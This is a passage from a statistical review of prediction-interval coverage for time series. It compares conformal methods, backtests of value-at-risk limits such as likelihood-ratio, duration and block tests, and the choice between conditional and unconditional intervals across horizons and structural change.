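Stocker and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated series of 900 values, with 300 each for training, calibration and testing. All the methods used the same fixed linear autoregression, though one averaged it over resampled fits. The target coverage was 90%, and each test was repeated 50 times. Three series were stationary, and the mean of the fourth rose by one innovation standard deviation at the start of the test period.

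The comparison included two methods not described above. Block conformal prediction treats short blocks of data, rather than individual errors, as exchangeable. The ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) method averages models fitted to resampled data and keeps replacing the oldest errors with new ones.

| Method | Coverage, stationary series | Coverage after the shift | Width, stationary series |
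|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | close to 90% | 84% | among the shorter |
| Block conformal | visibly below 90% | 81–84% | not comparable, as coverage is too low |
| Equal weights on the last 50 errors | close to 90% | 81% | among the shorter |
| Exponential or linear weights | close to 90% | close to 90% | among the shorter |
| ACI | close to 90% | close to 90% | among the shorter |
| EnbPI | close to 90% | close to 90% | widest |

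Stocker and colleagues conclude that plain split conformal prediction is sufficient for stationary series, which is reasonable if the aim is average coverage. But coverage can still depend heavily on the last value. In one of their stationary series, the variance of the next value is 0.4 plus half the square of the last value. (They label it GARCH(1,1), but it has no lagged variance, so it is Engle's original ARCH model.) For this series, a fixed band with 90% average coverage contains the next value about 98% of the time after a last value of 0, but only 64% of the time after a last value of 2.

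ACI and EnbPI can adapt to the shift because they use outcomes from the test period. The success of exponential and linear weights is harder to explain because, in the set-up that Stocker and colleagues describe, these methods weight only calibration errors, all of which come from before the shift.

### Conditional coverage over one or several steps

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, measure coverage in different regions of the predictors. Their method, TRACK, gives more weight to past errors from dates when the predictors were close to their current values. In one simulation, the outcome had two predictors, each between 0 and 1, and its standard deviation was 0.5 plus three times their product. He and Yang generated 5,000 observations, tested 90% intervals on the last 1,000, and repeated this 100 times.

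| Method | Overall coverage | Both predictors low | One low, one high | Both high | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 89.8% | 99.5% | 95% | 70.6% | 4.58 |
| ACI | 90.0% | 99.5% | 95% | 71.4% | 4.65 |
| SPCI | 85.7% | 97.5% | 90% | 64.8% | 4.08 |
| TRACK | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90% | 89.3% | 4.19 |

Split conformal prediction and ACI had the right overall coverage but missed almost three outcomes in ten where uncertainty was greatest. TRACK had nearly equal coverage in all regions, and its intervals were 9% shorter on average than the split conformal ones. SPCI adapts its interval widths to recent errors, but the predictors in this simulation were independent from date to date, so those errors were almost no help in predicting the size of the next one.

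The results were less even when the predictor followed an ARMA process (an autoregression whose errors are correlated) and the innovations followed a GARCH model. Split conformal coverage was 73%, 95% and 55% for low, middle and high values of the predictor. Coverage for the version of TRACK that uses absolute errors was 85%, 90% and 87%, but its intervals had an average width of 7.8, compared with 6.3 for split conformal. He and Yang grouped these results by the predictor and not by volatility, so they do not show whether coverage held when volatility was high.

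The absolute-error version also had more even coverage in two real applications. For hourly output from a Texas wind farm, its regional coverage ranged from 89% to 91%, compared with 79% to 95% for split conformal prediction, and its intervals were 12% shorter. For hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., its regional coverage ranged from 88% to 91%, compared with 81% to 100% for split conformal prediction.

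Covering several future values at once is harder than covering one. If ten 90% intervals had independent errors, all ten would contain their outcomes only 35% of the time. For this reason, He and Yang build a joint region for the whole path. They divide the squared error at each horizon by the recent average squared error at that horizon, then average these ratios to get a score. The region contains every path whose score is below a limit estimated from dates with similar predictors.

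The joint region was compared with separate intervals for each horizon, whose individual levels were raised enough to secure joint coverage. In the simulation with two predictors, both methods contained the full three-step path about 90% of the time. Regional coverage was close to 90% everywhere for the joint region, but ranged from 82% to 93% for the separate intervals. The joint region's average length per dimension was also 5% smaller at three steps and 18% smaller at ten.

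Local weighting can fail when few past dates resemble the present one. In the GARCH simulation, the three-step joint region had a median size of 32 but a mean of 113, because a single extreme error sometimes determined the limit.

He and Yang show that conditioning on more predictors requires more data. If the error distribution changes smoothly with $d$ predictors, the main term in their bound on the conditional coverage error is of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Halving this term takes 8 times as much data with one predictor, 16 times with two and 128 times with five. A second term grows with the forecast's memory and horizon. They prove that no method can improve on the combined rate for all the series and scoring rules they consider.

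### Pretrained forecasting models

Some recent models learn from large collections of time series and can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five of them and found them consistently better calibrated than two baseline models, with intervals that did not generally tend to be too narrow or too wide. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another such model, reports that the share of outcomes below each of eleven forecast quantiles was within 1.4 percentage points of its target, although the two bands tested covered fewer outcomes than their stated level. It also notes that a model could pass this kind of check by ignoring the recent past and always issuing the long-run distribution. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore measures calibration separately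 by horizon and by the value of the forecast quantile. These measures often revealed substantial errors that were hidden in pooled results. Recalibrating on the earliest 20% of forecasts reduced the average calibration error measured by horizon in 62% of model-dataset combinations, but only partly corrected errors that varied with the forecast value.

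## Testing whether coverage holds in every state

A forecaster who has issued enough intervals can check coverage by comparing them with the outcomes, whatever method produced the intervals. Counting misses tests only average coverage. To test conditional coverage, the forecaster has to check whether anything known at the forecast origin helps predict a miss.

### Why counting misses is not enough

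An unconditional limit can have about the right number of misses and still miss several times in a row in turbulent periods, as happened with McNeil and Frey's daily returns. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, point out that large losses in rapid succession are more likely to bankrupt an institution. They describe earlier work by Berkowitz and O'Brien, who found that losses at six large American banks exceeded the banks' loss limits less often than expected, but that the excesses were large and appeared to cluster in time and across banks.

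Each of these limits is a *value-at-risk*, the loss that a bank should exceed with a stated probability, such as 1%. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Lopez, 1999) describes the rule that American regulators began to enforce in 1998, which counts misses, the days when a bank's loss exceeds its 1% limit, over 250 trading days. A model with four or fewer misses counted as acceptably accurate. With ten or more, the bank had to hold more capital and improve its risk management. An accurate model has four or fewer misses about 89% of the time. But the rule did not distinguish four misses on consecutive days from four spread over the year.

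### Three likelihood-ratio tests

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, set out to test coverage conditionally, because existing checks mostly assumed constant variance and looked only at the average. The tests use the order of hits and misses as well as their number. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the interval for date $t$ misses and 0 if it hits, and let $\alpha$ be the intended miss rate. The null hypothesis is

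$$P(I_t=1\mid I_{t-1},I_{t-2},\ldots)=\alpha .$$

Misses have probability $\alpha$ conditional on all earlier hits and misses if and only if they are independent and each has probability $\alpha$. This condition uses only the earlier hits and misses, which is much less than the forecaster knew.

Under the alternative hypothesis, the probability of a miss depends on whether the previous interval missed. It is $\pi_{01}$ after a hit and $\pi_{11}$ after a miss. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of times a miss followed a hit, and define $n_{00}$, $n_{10}$ and $n_{11}$ in the same way. The estimates are

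$$\hat\pi_{01}=\frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}},\qquad \hat\pi_{11}=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{10}+n_{11}},\qquad \hat\pi=\frac{n_{01}+n_{11}}{n_{00}+n_{01}+n_{10}+n_{11}},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the overall miss rate. The log-likelihood of the observed sequence is

$$\ell(\pi_{01},\pi_{11})=n_{00}\ln(1-\pi_{01})+n_{01}\ln\pi_{01}+n_{10}\ln(1-\pi_{11})+n_{11}\ln\pi_{11}.$$

Each test compares the log-likelihood with and without a restriction:

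$$LR_{\text{freq}}=2\,[\ell(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)-\ell(\alpha,\alpha)],$$

$$LR_{\text{ind}}=2\,[\ell(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})-\ell(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)],$$

$$LR_{\text{joint}}=2\,[\ell(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})-\ell(\alpha,\alpha)]=LR_{\text{freq}}+LR_{\text{ind}}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, each statistic follows a chi-squared distribution and has a 5% probability of exceeding the critical value.

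Suppose 1,000 intervals with an intended miss rate of 5% give 999 transitions: 911 from hit to hit, 38 from hit to miss, 38 from miss to hit and 12 from miss to miss. The overall miss rate is $50/999$, or 5.0%, but it is 4.0% after a hit and 24% after a miss. The log-likelihood is −187.06 with separate miss rates and −198.46 with a common one, so the independence statistic is $2\times11.40=22.8$.

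| Test | Null hypothesis | Degrees of freedom | 5% critical value | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | $\pi=0.05$ | 1 | 3.84 | below 0.001 |
| Independence | $\pi_{01}=\pi_{11}$ | 1 | 3.84 | 22.8 |
| Both jointly | $\pi_{01}=\pi_{11}=0.05$ | 2 | 5.99 | 22.8 |

If the misses were independent, only two or three would follow another miss on average, and a statistic of 22.8 or more would arise in about two of every million samples. The intervals miss almost exactly as often as intended overall, but after a miss, a forecaster should have expected the next interval to miss about one time in four.

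Christoffersen demonstrated the method on exchange-rate forecasting procedures recommended in risk management.

### Failures that these tests can overlook

The independence test compares only neighbouring dates. Volatility often changes slowly, so coverage may differ greatly from month to month even when a miss on one day does little to predict a miss on the next. Suppose an interval misses 1% of the time in calm spells and 9% in turbulent ones, with each kind of spell lasting for months and making up half the sample. The average miss rate is 5%. The chance of a miss is 8.2% after a miss and 4.8% after a hit. With 1,000 forecasts, the test would usually fail to detect such a small difference.

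Coverage is also hard to test when misses are rare. An accurate 99% interval produces two or three misses in 250 forecasts, usually with no two in a row. About 8% of such samples contain no misses, so the usual likelihood-ratio statistics can't be calculated. Lopez simulated 500 forecasts from a range of wrong models and found that, in most cases, the available tests detected the error less than three-quarters of the time. The tests generally seemed better at detecting a wrong distribution shape than a wrong model of changing variance.

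Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that Christoffersen's approach is also inappropriate when volatility is periodic, as it often is within a trading day. Suppose a forecaster issues four intervals a day, which miss 17% of the time at the opening and 1% of the time in each later session. After a miss, the next interval misses only 1.8% of the time, compared with 5% overall, so misses appear to be slightly spread out. But the interval one full day after a miss has a 14.6% chance of missing too.

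Forecasts more than one step ahead need a different benchmark, because even correct intervals can have dependent misses. In an AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$, successive two-step forecast errors share an innovation and have a correlation of 0.49. A forecaster can avoid this dependence in two-step forecasts by testing the odd- and even-numbered forecasts separately, but each test then has half as many observations.

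### Tests based on durations and blocks

Christoffersen and Pelletier test the time between misses instead. If each interval misses independently with probability $p$, the number of dates $D$ from one miss to the next has

$$P(D=d)=(1-p)^{d-1}p .$$

If coverage holds in every state, the chance of a miss on the next date is $p$, however long it has been since the last miss. The mean wait between misses is then $1/p$, or 20 dates for a 95% interval. If misses cluster, there are too many short waits, within turbulent periods, and too many long ones, across calm periods. The chance of a miss is then high just after a miss and falls as the wait continues.

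The test fits a Weibull distribution to the waits between misses. Its parameter $b$ determines how the chance of a miss changes with the time since the last one. The chance is constant when $b=1$ and falls with time when $b<1$, so the null hypothesis is $b=1$. An incomplete wait at either end of the sample counts as a wait of at least the observed length.

Misses may be too rare for chi-squared critical values to be reliable, so Christoffersen and Pelletier calculate p-values by simulation. They generate 9,999 sequences of independent hits and misses with the intended miss rate and count how often the simulated test statistic is larger than the observed one. The simulation is simple because the null hypothesis specifies the whole distribution of the sequence.

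Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, divide the sequence into blocks of $N$ dates and count the misses $y$ in each. If coverage is correct, $y$ has a binomial distribution, and its deviation from the expected count, $d=y-N\alpha$, satisfies two conditions on average. The following quantities both have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$P_1=\frac{-d}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}},\qquad P_2=\frac{d^2-(1-2\alpha)\,d-N\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2N(N-1)}} .$$

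The average of $P_1$ shows whether the miss rate is right. When it is right, the average of $P_2$ shows whether the counts vary between blocks as much as independent misses would. With $B$ blocks, the test statistic is

$$J=\frac1B\left[\Big(\sum P_1\Big)^2+\Big(\sum P_2\Big)^2\right],$$

which has approximately a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

This test has an advantage over the independence test because $P_2$ is proportional to the sum of $(I_t-\alpha)(I_s-\alpha)$ over all pairs of different dates in the block. In a block of 25 dates, only 24 of the 300 pairs are neighbours. In the example with miss rates of 1% and 9%, the variance of the block counts is 2.15, compared with 1.19 for independent misses. With 40 blocks, this test would usually detect the failure that the independence test usually overlooks.

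Both groups tested their methods on simulated returns from the same GARCH model, in which innovations are fat-tailed and volatility responds more strongly to losses than to gains. They computed the intervals by *historical simulation*, which takes the loss limit from the percentiles of recent returns. Christoffersen and Pelletier say that many practitioners value this method because it doesn't require a model. It is unconditional, except that the sample of recent returns moves forward over time. The table shows how often each test, at the 5% significance level, rejected 5% limits based on the last 250 returns.

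| Forecasts | Independence test | Duration test | Joint test | Block test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 47% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 74% | 44% | 91% |
| 1,500 | 60% | 88% | 50% | 97% |

The independence and duration results come from Christoffersen and Pelletier, and the joint and block results come from Dumitrescu and colleagues. The joint and block tests also respond to a wrong miss rate, so it is fair to compare them with each other but not with the independence and duration tests. With 250 forecasts, the block test detected 52% of failures and the joint test detected 34%. When the limits were meant to miss 1% of the time, the block test detected 37% of failures with 250 forecasts and 72% with 1,000. Blocks of 20 to 40 dates worked best.

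Dumitrescu and colleagues then applied the tests to real returns, using intervals they expected to be wrong. They fitted a constant-variance AR(1) to 1,000 daily returns and made 250 forecasts, once for the S&P 500 in the 1950s and once for the Japanese Nikkei index around 1990. For one-step 95% intervals on the Nikkei, the joint likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.34 and the block test 0.002. For the S&P 500, the p-values were 0.053 and below 0.0001. A forecaster who used only the likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would have accepted both sets of intervals.

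### Testing against what the forecaster knew

All the tests so far use only the sequence of hits and misses, so they can't detect a failure that leaves no pattern in that sequence. For example, if the states in the two-state series are independent from date to date, no test based on the sequence alone can reject the rule with the shortest average length, however long the record.

A forecaster who also recorded the state could reject it easily. With 500 dates in each state, the expected difference between the volatile and calm miss rates is 5.8 percentage points, and its standard error is about 1.4 points. The general approach is to regress the misses on variables known at the forecast origin:

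$$I_t-\alpha=b_0+b_1I_{t-1}+b_2x_{t-1}+\text{error}.$$

If coverage is correct given these variables, all the coefficients are zero. The variable $x_{t-1}$ might be a volatility forecast, the last value of another series or the width of the interval. Logistic regression tests the same thing but keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. Clements and Taylor propose a regression-based test that can allow for periodic volatility, for example by giving each time of day its own coefficient. They also modify Christoffersen's test to detect dependence at a lag of one cycle. They found that the original and revised tests led to different conclusions about intervals for returns on futures on the FTSE 100, the main British share index.

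A regression test can miss a coverage failure if it uses the wrong variable. In the temperature example, the unconditional interval misses often after very warm days and after very cold ones. A straight-line regression of misses on today's departure would find no relationship, because the two effects cancel. Regressing on the size of the departure would reveal the failure. Separate regressions for misses above and below the interval would also reveal it, since temperatures tend to exceed the upper limit after warm days and fall below the lower limit after cold ones.

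Comparing coverage between groups of dates is simpler but needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that coverage is 90% instead of 95% in one state, a forecaster needs about 185 dates in that state. If the state occurs on 10% of dates, that means about 1,850 forecasts. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent groups and correct coverage in all of them, the chance of at least one rejection at the 5% level is 40%.

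In *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023) use conditional coverage to compare models instead of accepting or rejecting one. They estimate each interval's coverage conditional on the predictors from all the competing models, then average a loss based on the gap between this coverage and its target. With a squared loss, this average resembles Kabaila and He's measure but is calculated from data instead of a known model.

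Corradi and colleagues apply the method to forecasts of the lower percentiles of economic growth. The benchmark model predicted growth from an index of financial conditions. No competing model beat it for quarterly GDP growth, but for monthly industrial production, some models using other financial indicators did better one quarter ahead. Corradi and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the larger monthly sample, which gives the test more power.

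### Splitting the interval score into three parts

A rejection shows that coverage is wrong somewhere but does not show how much it matters. Allen and colleagues measure this by splitting the average interval score (width plus a penalty for misses) into three parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}.$$

*Uncertainty* is the score of the best fixed interval, taken from the long-run distribution of the outcomes. The other two parts use corrected intervals, which replace each interval the forecaster issued with the correct percentiles for all the dates on which it was issued. *Discrimination* is how much better the corrected intervals score than the fixed one, and *miscalibration* is how much better they score than the issued ones. Discrimination therefore measures the useful information in the forecasts, and miscalibration measures how much worse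 the score is because the forecaster used that information wrongly.

An unconditional interval with the right percentiles has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, because the issued, corrected and fixed intervals are identical. In the temperature example, uncertainty is 23.4, and the conditional interval's discrimination of 9.4 reduces its score to 14.0.

For the two-state series, the scores in the earlier comparison split as follows:

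| Rule | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 12.38 | 3.03 | 0 | 9.35 |
| Shortest on average | 12.38 | 3.03 | 0.27 | 9.62 |
| Fixed band | 12.38 | 0 | 0 | 12.38 |

The state can be inferred from the shortest-average rule's interval as well as from the conditional interval, so the two have equal discrimination. The shortest-average interval's miscalibration of 0.27 comes from uneven coverage, which cannot be detected from the hit sequence.

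In real data, most intervals occur only once, so the forecaster cannot collect identical ones. Allen and colleagues assume that outcomes tend to be higher when both limits of the interval are higher. They estimate the correct percentiles with isotonic regression, a method that requires its fitted values to rise with the predictor but does not otherwise restrict their shape. They recommend at least 500 forecasts.

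One test used 1,000 forecasts from the simulation set-up of Gneiting and colleagues, in which the forecaster can know the mean of the next outcome. For 90% intervals, the ideal forecaster scored 4.23 (lower is better) with 88% coverage, and the unconditional forecaster scored 5.92 with 91% coverage. A third forecaster knew the mean but always centred the interval one unit too high or too low. Its coverage was 73% and its score was 6.55, worse than the unconditional forecaster's. After correction, its intervals had about 90% coverage and an average width of 3.86, compared with 4.56 for the corrected unconditional intervals. The third forecaster therefore had useful information, but its miscalibration worsened its original score by more than that information improved it.

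The ordering assumption is a problem when only volatility changes. In a GARCH series with a constant mean, a higher volatility forecast raises the upper limit and lowers the lower one, so one interval lies inside the other and the method cannot rank them. If almost no pairs can be ranked, each outcome has to serve as its own comparison group and the estimates mean little. Decomposing the score of each limit separately avoids this, because the upper limits can be ranked by forecast volatility, and so can the lower limits.

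### How precisely a record measures coverage

Clustering also makes the observed miss rate less precise. In the example with 999 transitions, its standard error is 0.84 percentage points with the estimated dependence, but would be 0.69 points if the misses were independent. A frequency test that assumes independence will therefore reject correct average coverage too often.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out this sampling error for split conformal intervals, which take their width from past forecast errors. If the forecaster sets the width from $n$ errors and tests it on the next $m$ forecasts, the standard error of the observed coverage is approximately

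$$\sigma_{\text{cov}}\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m},\qquad \sigma_{\text{cov}}^2=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\operatorname{Cov}(I_0,I_k).$$

The $1/n$ term comes from error in the estimated width, and the $1/m$ term comes from random variation in the test period. When the misses are independent, only the $k=0$ term in the sum remains, so $\sigma_{\text{cov}}^2=\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Positive dependence between misses makes the sum larger.

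Zhai and colleagues simulated two series with changing volatility and used fixed-width intervals with 90% intended coverage. One series followed an ARCH model. The other followed a *stochastic volatility* model, in which volatility has random shocks of its own and does not depend on past returns. They calculated the range that should contain the observed coverage in 95% of samples if misses were independent. With about 524,000 observations in each period, the range contained the observed coverage in 84% of samples for the ARCH series and 68% for the stochastic volatility series.

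More data would not solve this problem, because the true standard error and the one that assumes independence shrink at the same rate. The true one was 1.40 times as large for the ARCH series and 1.97 times for the other series. With 1,000 observations in each period, assuming independence gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Coverage of 87% would then be significantly below 90%, but if the true standard error is about twice as large, the 3-point shortfall is not significant.

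To estimate the correct standard error, Zhai and colleagues divide the calibration period into blocks, calculate the coverage in each, and multiply the variance of these coverages by the block length. This product estimates $\sigma_{\text{cov}}^2$. With 512 observations in each period, there are only eight blocks. A test meant to reject correct coverage 5% of the time then rejected it in 11% of ARCH samples and 13% of stochastic volatility samples. Using critical values from Student's t distribution reduced these rates to 5% and 6%.

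This correction is for testing average coverage when misses may cluster. Clustering in a one-step interval's misses is still a failure of conditional coverage, because the misses are independent if the interval has the right coverage given the whole past. Only a one-step interval that fails conditional coverage therefore needs a wider margin of error for its test-period coverage.

The margin can be very wide when a series has *long memory*, meaning that its autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. In the most persistent series that Zhai and colleagues simulated, the central 95% of observed coverages ran from 84.3% to 94.0%, even with more than a million observations in each period. The distribution of observed coverage was also no longer normal. They estimated this distribution by repeatedly setting the width on one shorter stretch of the calibration period and testing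 it on the next. A test based on these repetitions rejected correct coverage in 5.7% of samples, compared with 44% for a standard bootstrap that resamples blocks of data.

The same method changed the conclusion for hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes and covered about 91.2%. A test that ignored dependence rejected 90% coverage, but the test that allowed for dependence did not.

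## When the unconditional interval is the better choice

If the forecaster knows the true model, the conditional interval never has a worse expected interval score than the unconditional one. A forecaster may still prefer the unconditional interval when the target is so far ahead that the history barely matters, when the target date is not yet known, or when the conditional model is badly estimated or out of date. In financial markets, acting on an interval that widens in a crisis can also be costly, even if the interval is correct.

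### How far ahead volatility can be forecast

The two intervals converge as the horizon grows. In the AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$, their widths differ by less than 1% at ten steps. A volatility shock fades more slowly, with a half-life of 13.5 days in the GARCH example and about 93 days in the model fitted to the Madrid index. Those half-lives depend on the GARCH model being right. In *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1998) developed a way to find how far ahead volatility forecasts are useful without relying on a volatility model.

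At each horizon, they check whether the misses of a constant interval cluster. If they do, volatility is predictable at that horizon.

Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998), in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*, applied the method to 6,327 daily observations of the Dow Jones composite index of 65 American shares, from January 1974 to April 1998. For each horizon from 1 to 20 trading days, they added up the daily returns over separate periods of that length and counted each total as a hit if it fell within two standard deviations and a miss otherwise. They measured clustering with a runs test, which counts the unbroken strings of hits or misses, and there are fewer of these than expected if misses cluster. They also subtracted the miss rate after a hit from the miss rate after a miss. This difference is zero for independent misses, and was 0.20 in the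 earlier example with 999 transitions.

Both measures showed clear clustering at horizons of up to a week. The evidence was mixed at two to three weeks, and there was no evidence of clustering beyond three weeks. Christoffersen and Diebold found similar results for shares, currencies and bonds in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, where volatility generally seemed predictable for less than ten trading days. For longer horizons, Christoffersen and colleagues recommend putting more effort into modelling the extreme tails of the return distribution and less into forecasting volatility.

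These results probably understate the useful horizon. The Dow Jones data contain only 316 separate 20-day returns, of which about 16 would fall outside the band. With so few misses, the difference between the two miss rates has to exceed about 0.11 to be significant. In the GARCH example with $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.85$, the correlation between one squared 20-day return and the next is only 0.07, and the correlation between misses is even smaller, so the test would usually fail to detect it.

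In that example, a forecaster who knows the daily returns could still do much better than the constant band. The interval for the 20-day return should be about 51% longer than the unconditional one if the next day's variance is 3, and 18% shorter if it is 0.5. The test does not detect this because it uses only whether the previous 20-day return fell outside the band. For a 60-day return, the interval should be 28% longer or 8% shorter, and for a year of 250 trading days, 8% longer or 2% shorter. Holzmann and Eulert's simulation also showed worthwhile gains at ten days and almost none at 66. For share returns, the unconditional interval therefore seems a safe default at horizons of several months, but not at two or three weeks.

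### Averages over long periods

Economic planners often need an interval for an average, such as average growth over the next decade. The last value affects forecasts of an average at longer horizons than it affects forecasts of a single date, because the average includes the near future. In the AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$, $\sigma=1$ and a last value of 4, the expected value 20 steps ahead is only 0.03 conditional standard deviations above the long-run mean. The expected average is 0.85 conditional standard deviations above it for the next 20 values and still 0.29 for the next 130.

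Chudý and colleagues compared intervals for such averages using daily S&P 500 returns from 1926 to 2014. They estimated every method from only 260 days at a time, about as many observations as a post-war quarterly economic series has. The target was the average return over the next 20 to 130 days, and the intended coverage was 90%.

One group of methods fitted autoregressive models, with or without GARCH innovations, either to the daily returns or to their rolling averages. A second group, based on work by Zhou and colleagues, centred the interval on the sample mean and took its width from the estimated long-run distribution of averages. The third, by Müller and Watson, used Bayesian methods to allow for several kinds of persistence. Its "robust" version is designed to give at least the stated coverage under all of them.

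| Method | Coverage, 20 days | Coverage, 130 days | Relative width, 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of daily returns | 82–83% | 63–69% | 0.57 |
| Model of rolling averages | 85% | 74–76% | 0.68–0.69 |
| Long-run distribution, Student's t | 88% | 78% | 0.70 |
| Long-run distribution, resampled percentiles | 90% | 82% | 0.77 |
| Müller and Watson, robust | 92% | 96% | 1.43 |

The last column compares each method's median width with the range that held the central 90% of the actual averages. The fitted models gave the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage. Conditioning is one possible reason. Another is that Chudý and colleagues left parameter error out of these models' intervals to save computing time. The record contains only 178 separate 130-day periods, so each coverage figure at that horizon has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Chance could explain the gap between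 82% and 76%, but not the gap between 82% and 63%.

Their results for the three-month US Treasury bill rate show the danger of applying the same reasoning to a persistent series. One of Müller and Watson's simpler intervals, which is centred on the sample mean and assumes no long-run persistence, contained 64% of the 20-day averages but only 25% of the 130-day averages. Intervals from an autoregressive model fitted to rolling averages contained 84% and 68%. Interest rates can stay far from their previous average for years, so 130 days is not a long horizon for them.

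A long-run distribution is also hard to estimate from a short sample, since 260 days contain only two separate 130-day averages. In simulations of a series with short memory and light tails, intervals built from the percentiles of past 130-day averages contained 48% of outcomes. Chudý and colleagues raised this share to 78% by resampling blocks of the data and smoothing the percentiles. For a series with long memory, the same changes raised the share from 37% to 58%.

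### When the date is not yet known

An engineer choosing equipment for the weather station may want it to work on 95% of days over the next decade. Today's temperature doesn't help with that choice, so the engineer needs the unconditional interval for departures, from −9.8 to 9.8 degrees. This is consistent with the relevance property because, for a day several years ahead, the distribution given today's temperature is almost identical to the long-run distribution. The unconditional interval therefore has the right conditional coverage too. If the engineer knows that the equipment will run only in winter, the conditioning set should include the season.

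A standing reserve raises the same problem when its holder must fix the amount in advance. In the two-state series, the conditional half-width averages 3.92, but a fixed reserve of that size would cover only 90% of outcomes, because the surplus in the calm state does not offset the shortage in the volatile one. A fixed reserve must be 4.93 to reach the intended coverage. A holder who can adjust the reserve once the state is known needs less on average, so the choice of interval depends on whether adjustment is possible and what it costs.

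Someone choosing a forecasting method before any data arrive should also average over histories, as Phillips's view of unconditional inference implies. But the method chosen this way may well be conditional. In the temperature example, the conditional interval has the better expected score, so a forecaster who doesn't yet know today's temperature should still plan to use it.

### Short samples and changed dynamics

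How wrong can a conditional model be before the long-run mean becomes the better forecast? Suppose a mean-zero AR(1) has coefficient $\phi$ and long-run variance $\gamma_0$, and the forecaster uses the coefficient $a$ instead. The average squared error one step ahead is

$$\gamma_0\,(1+a^2-2a\phi).$$

Forecasting the long-run mean gives a mean squared error of $\gamma_0$, so the conditional forecast is better whenever the estimate $a$ lies between 0 and $2\phi$. If the true coefficient $\phi$ is 0.8, almost any plausible estimate falls in this range. If $\phi$ is 0.2 and the sample has 25 observations, the standard error is about 0.20, and the estimate falls outside the range in roughly three samples out of ten.

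Errors in the shape of the distribution can matter as much. In McNeil and Frey's comparison, such errors made the miss rates of conditional limits with normal innovations less accurate than those of unconditional limits.

The effect of a structural change (a lasting change in the process that generates the series) depends on what changes. Suppose the forecaster has correctly estimated a mean of 0, $\phi=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$, then keeps those estimates after one feature of the series shifts. The table gives average coverage one step ahead, once the series has settled into its new behaviour.

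| Change | Conditional interval | Unconditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| The mean rises by 3 | 91% | 56% |
| The innovation standard deviation doubles | 67% | 67% |
| Persistence disappears, long-run variance unchanged | 64% | 95% |

The unconditional interval is safer only in the last case, where the old model still projects departures from the mean that no longer last. When the mean rises, the last value already reflects most of the change, so the conditional interval adjusts while the unconditional one does not. The common argument that the unconditional interval is more robust to structural change therefore applies to changes in the dynamics but not in the long-run distribution.

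Long-run distributions change, and estimates of them depend heavily on which years a forecaster includes. Using their preferred method, Chudý and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for average annual growth in US GDP per person over ten years. Quarterly data from 1947 gave −3.0% to 6.8%. Annual data from 1920, which include the Great Depression, gave −5.0% to 8.4%, an interval 38% wider. They also note that the US Congressional Budget Office's projections of January 2000 allowed for an average recession within ten years, but the 2008 recession was much worse than average.

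Chudý and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether a series has changed permanently or has a long memory, although the answer matters a great deal for long-term intervals. Recalibrating the interval on recent errors, as in adaptive conformal inference, avoids having to decide, but it takes time to respond.

### Central-bank uncertainty bands

Central banks face short samples and occasional structural change, and some measure the uncertainty of their forecasts by averaging past errors. Since November 2007, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has published its members' judgements of how uncertain their forecasts of economic activity and inflation are compared with the past. The benchmark for these judgements is the average root mean squared error of various private and government forecasters over the previous twenty years, as Reifschneider and Tulip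 (2017) describe in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*.

A band built from this benchmark around a current forecast has a conditional centre and a nearly unconditional width, which changes only as the twenty-year window moves. Suppose annual forecast errors typically have a size of 1, and one crisis year produces an error of 4. The root mean squared error rises to 1.32, so the band becomes 32% wider and stays that way for twenty years, until the crisis year leaves the window. The band then narrows abruptly, whatever the state of the economy.

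Giving more weight to recent errors makes the width respond faster but makes its estimate less precise. If each year's squared error has 80% of the weight of the following year's, the same crisis doubles the width at once, and ten years later the band is still 15% wider than before. With independent normal errors, a twenty-year average estimates the standard deviation with a standard error of about 16%, while the weighted version is effectively based on nine years and has a standard error of 24%. Faster adjustment is worthwhile only if periods of large errors last long enough for the wider band to be useful. Committee members can also use their published judgements to describe the present as more uncertain than usual, without re-estimating the benchmark.

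### Margin that rises in a crisis

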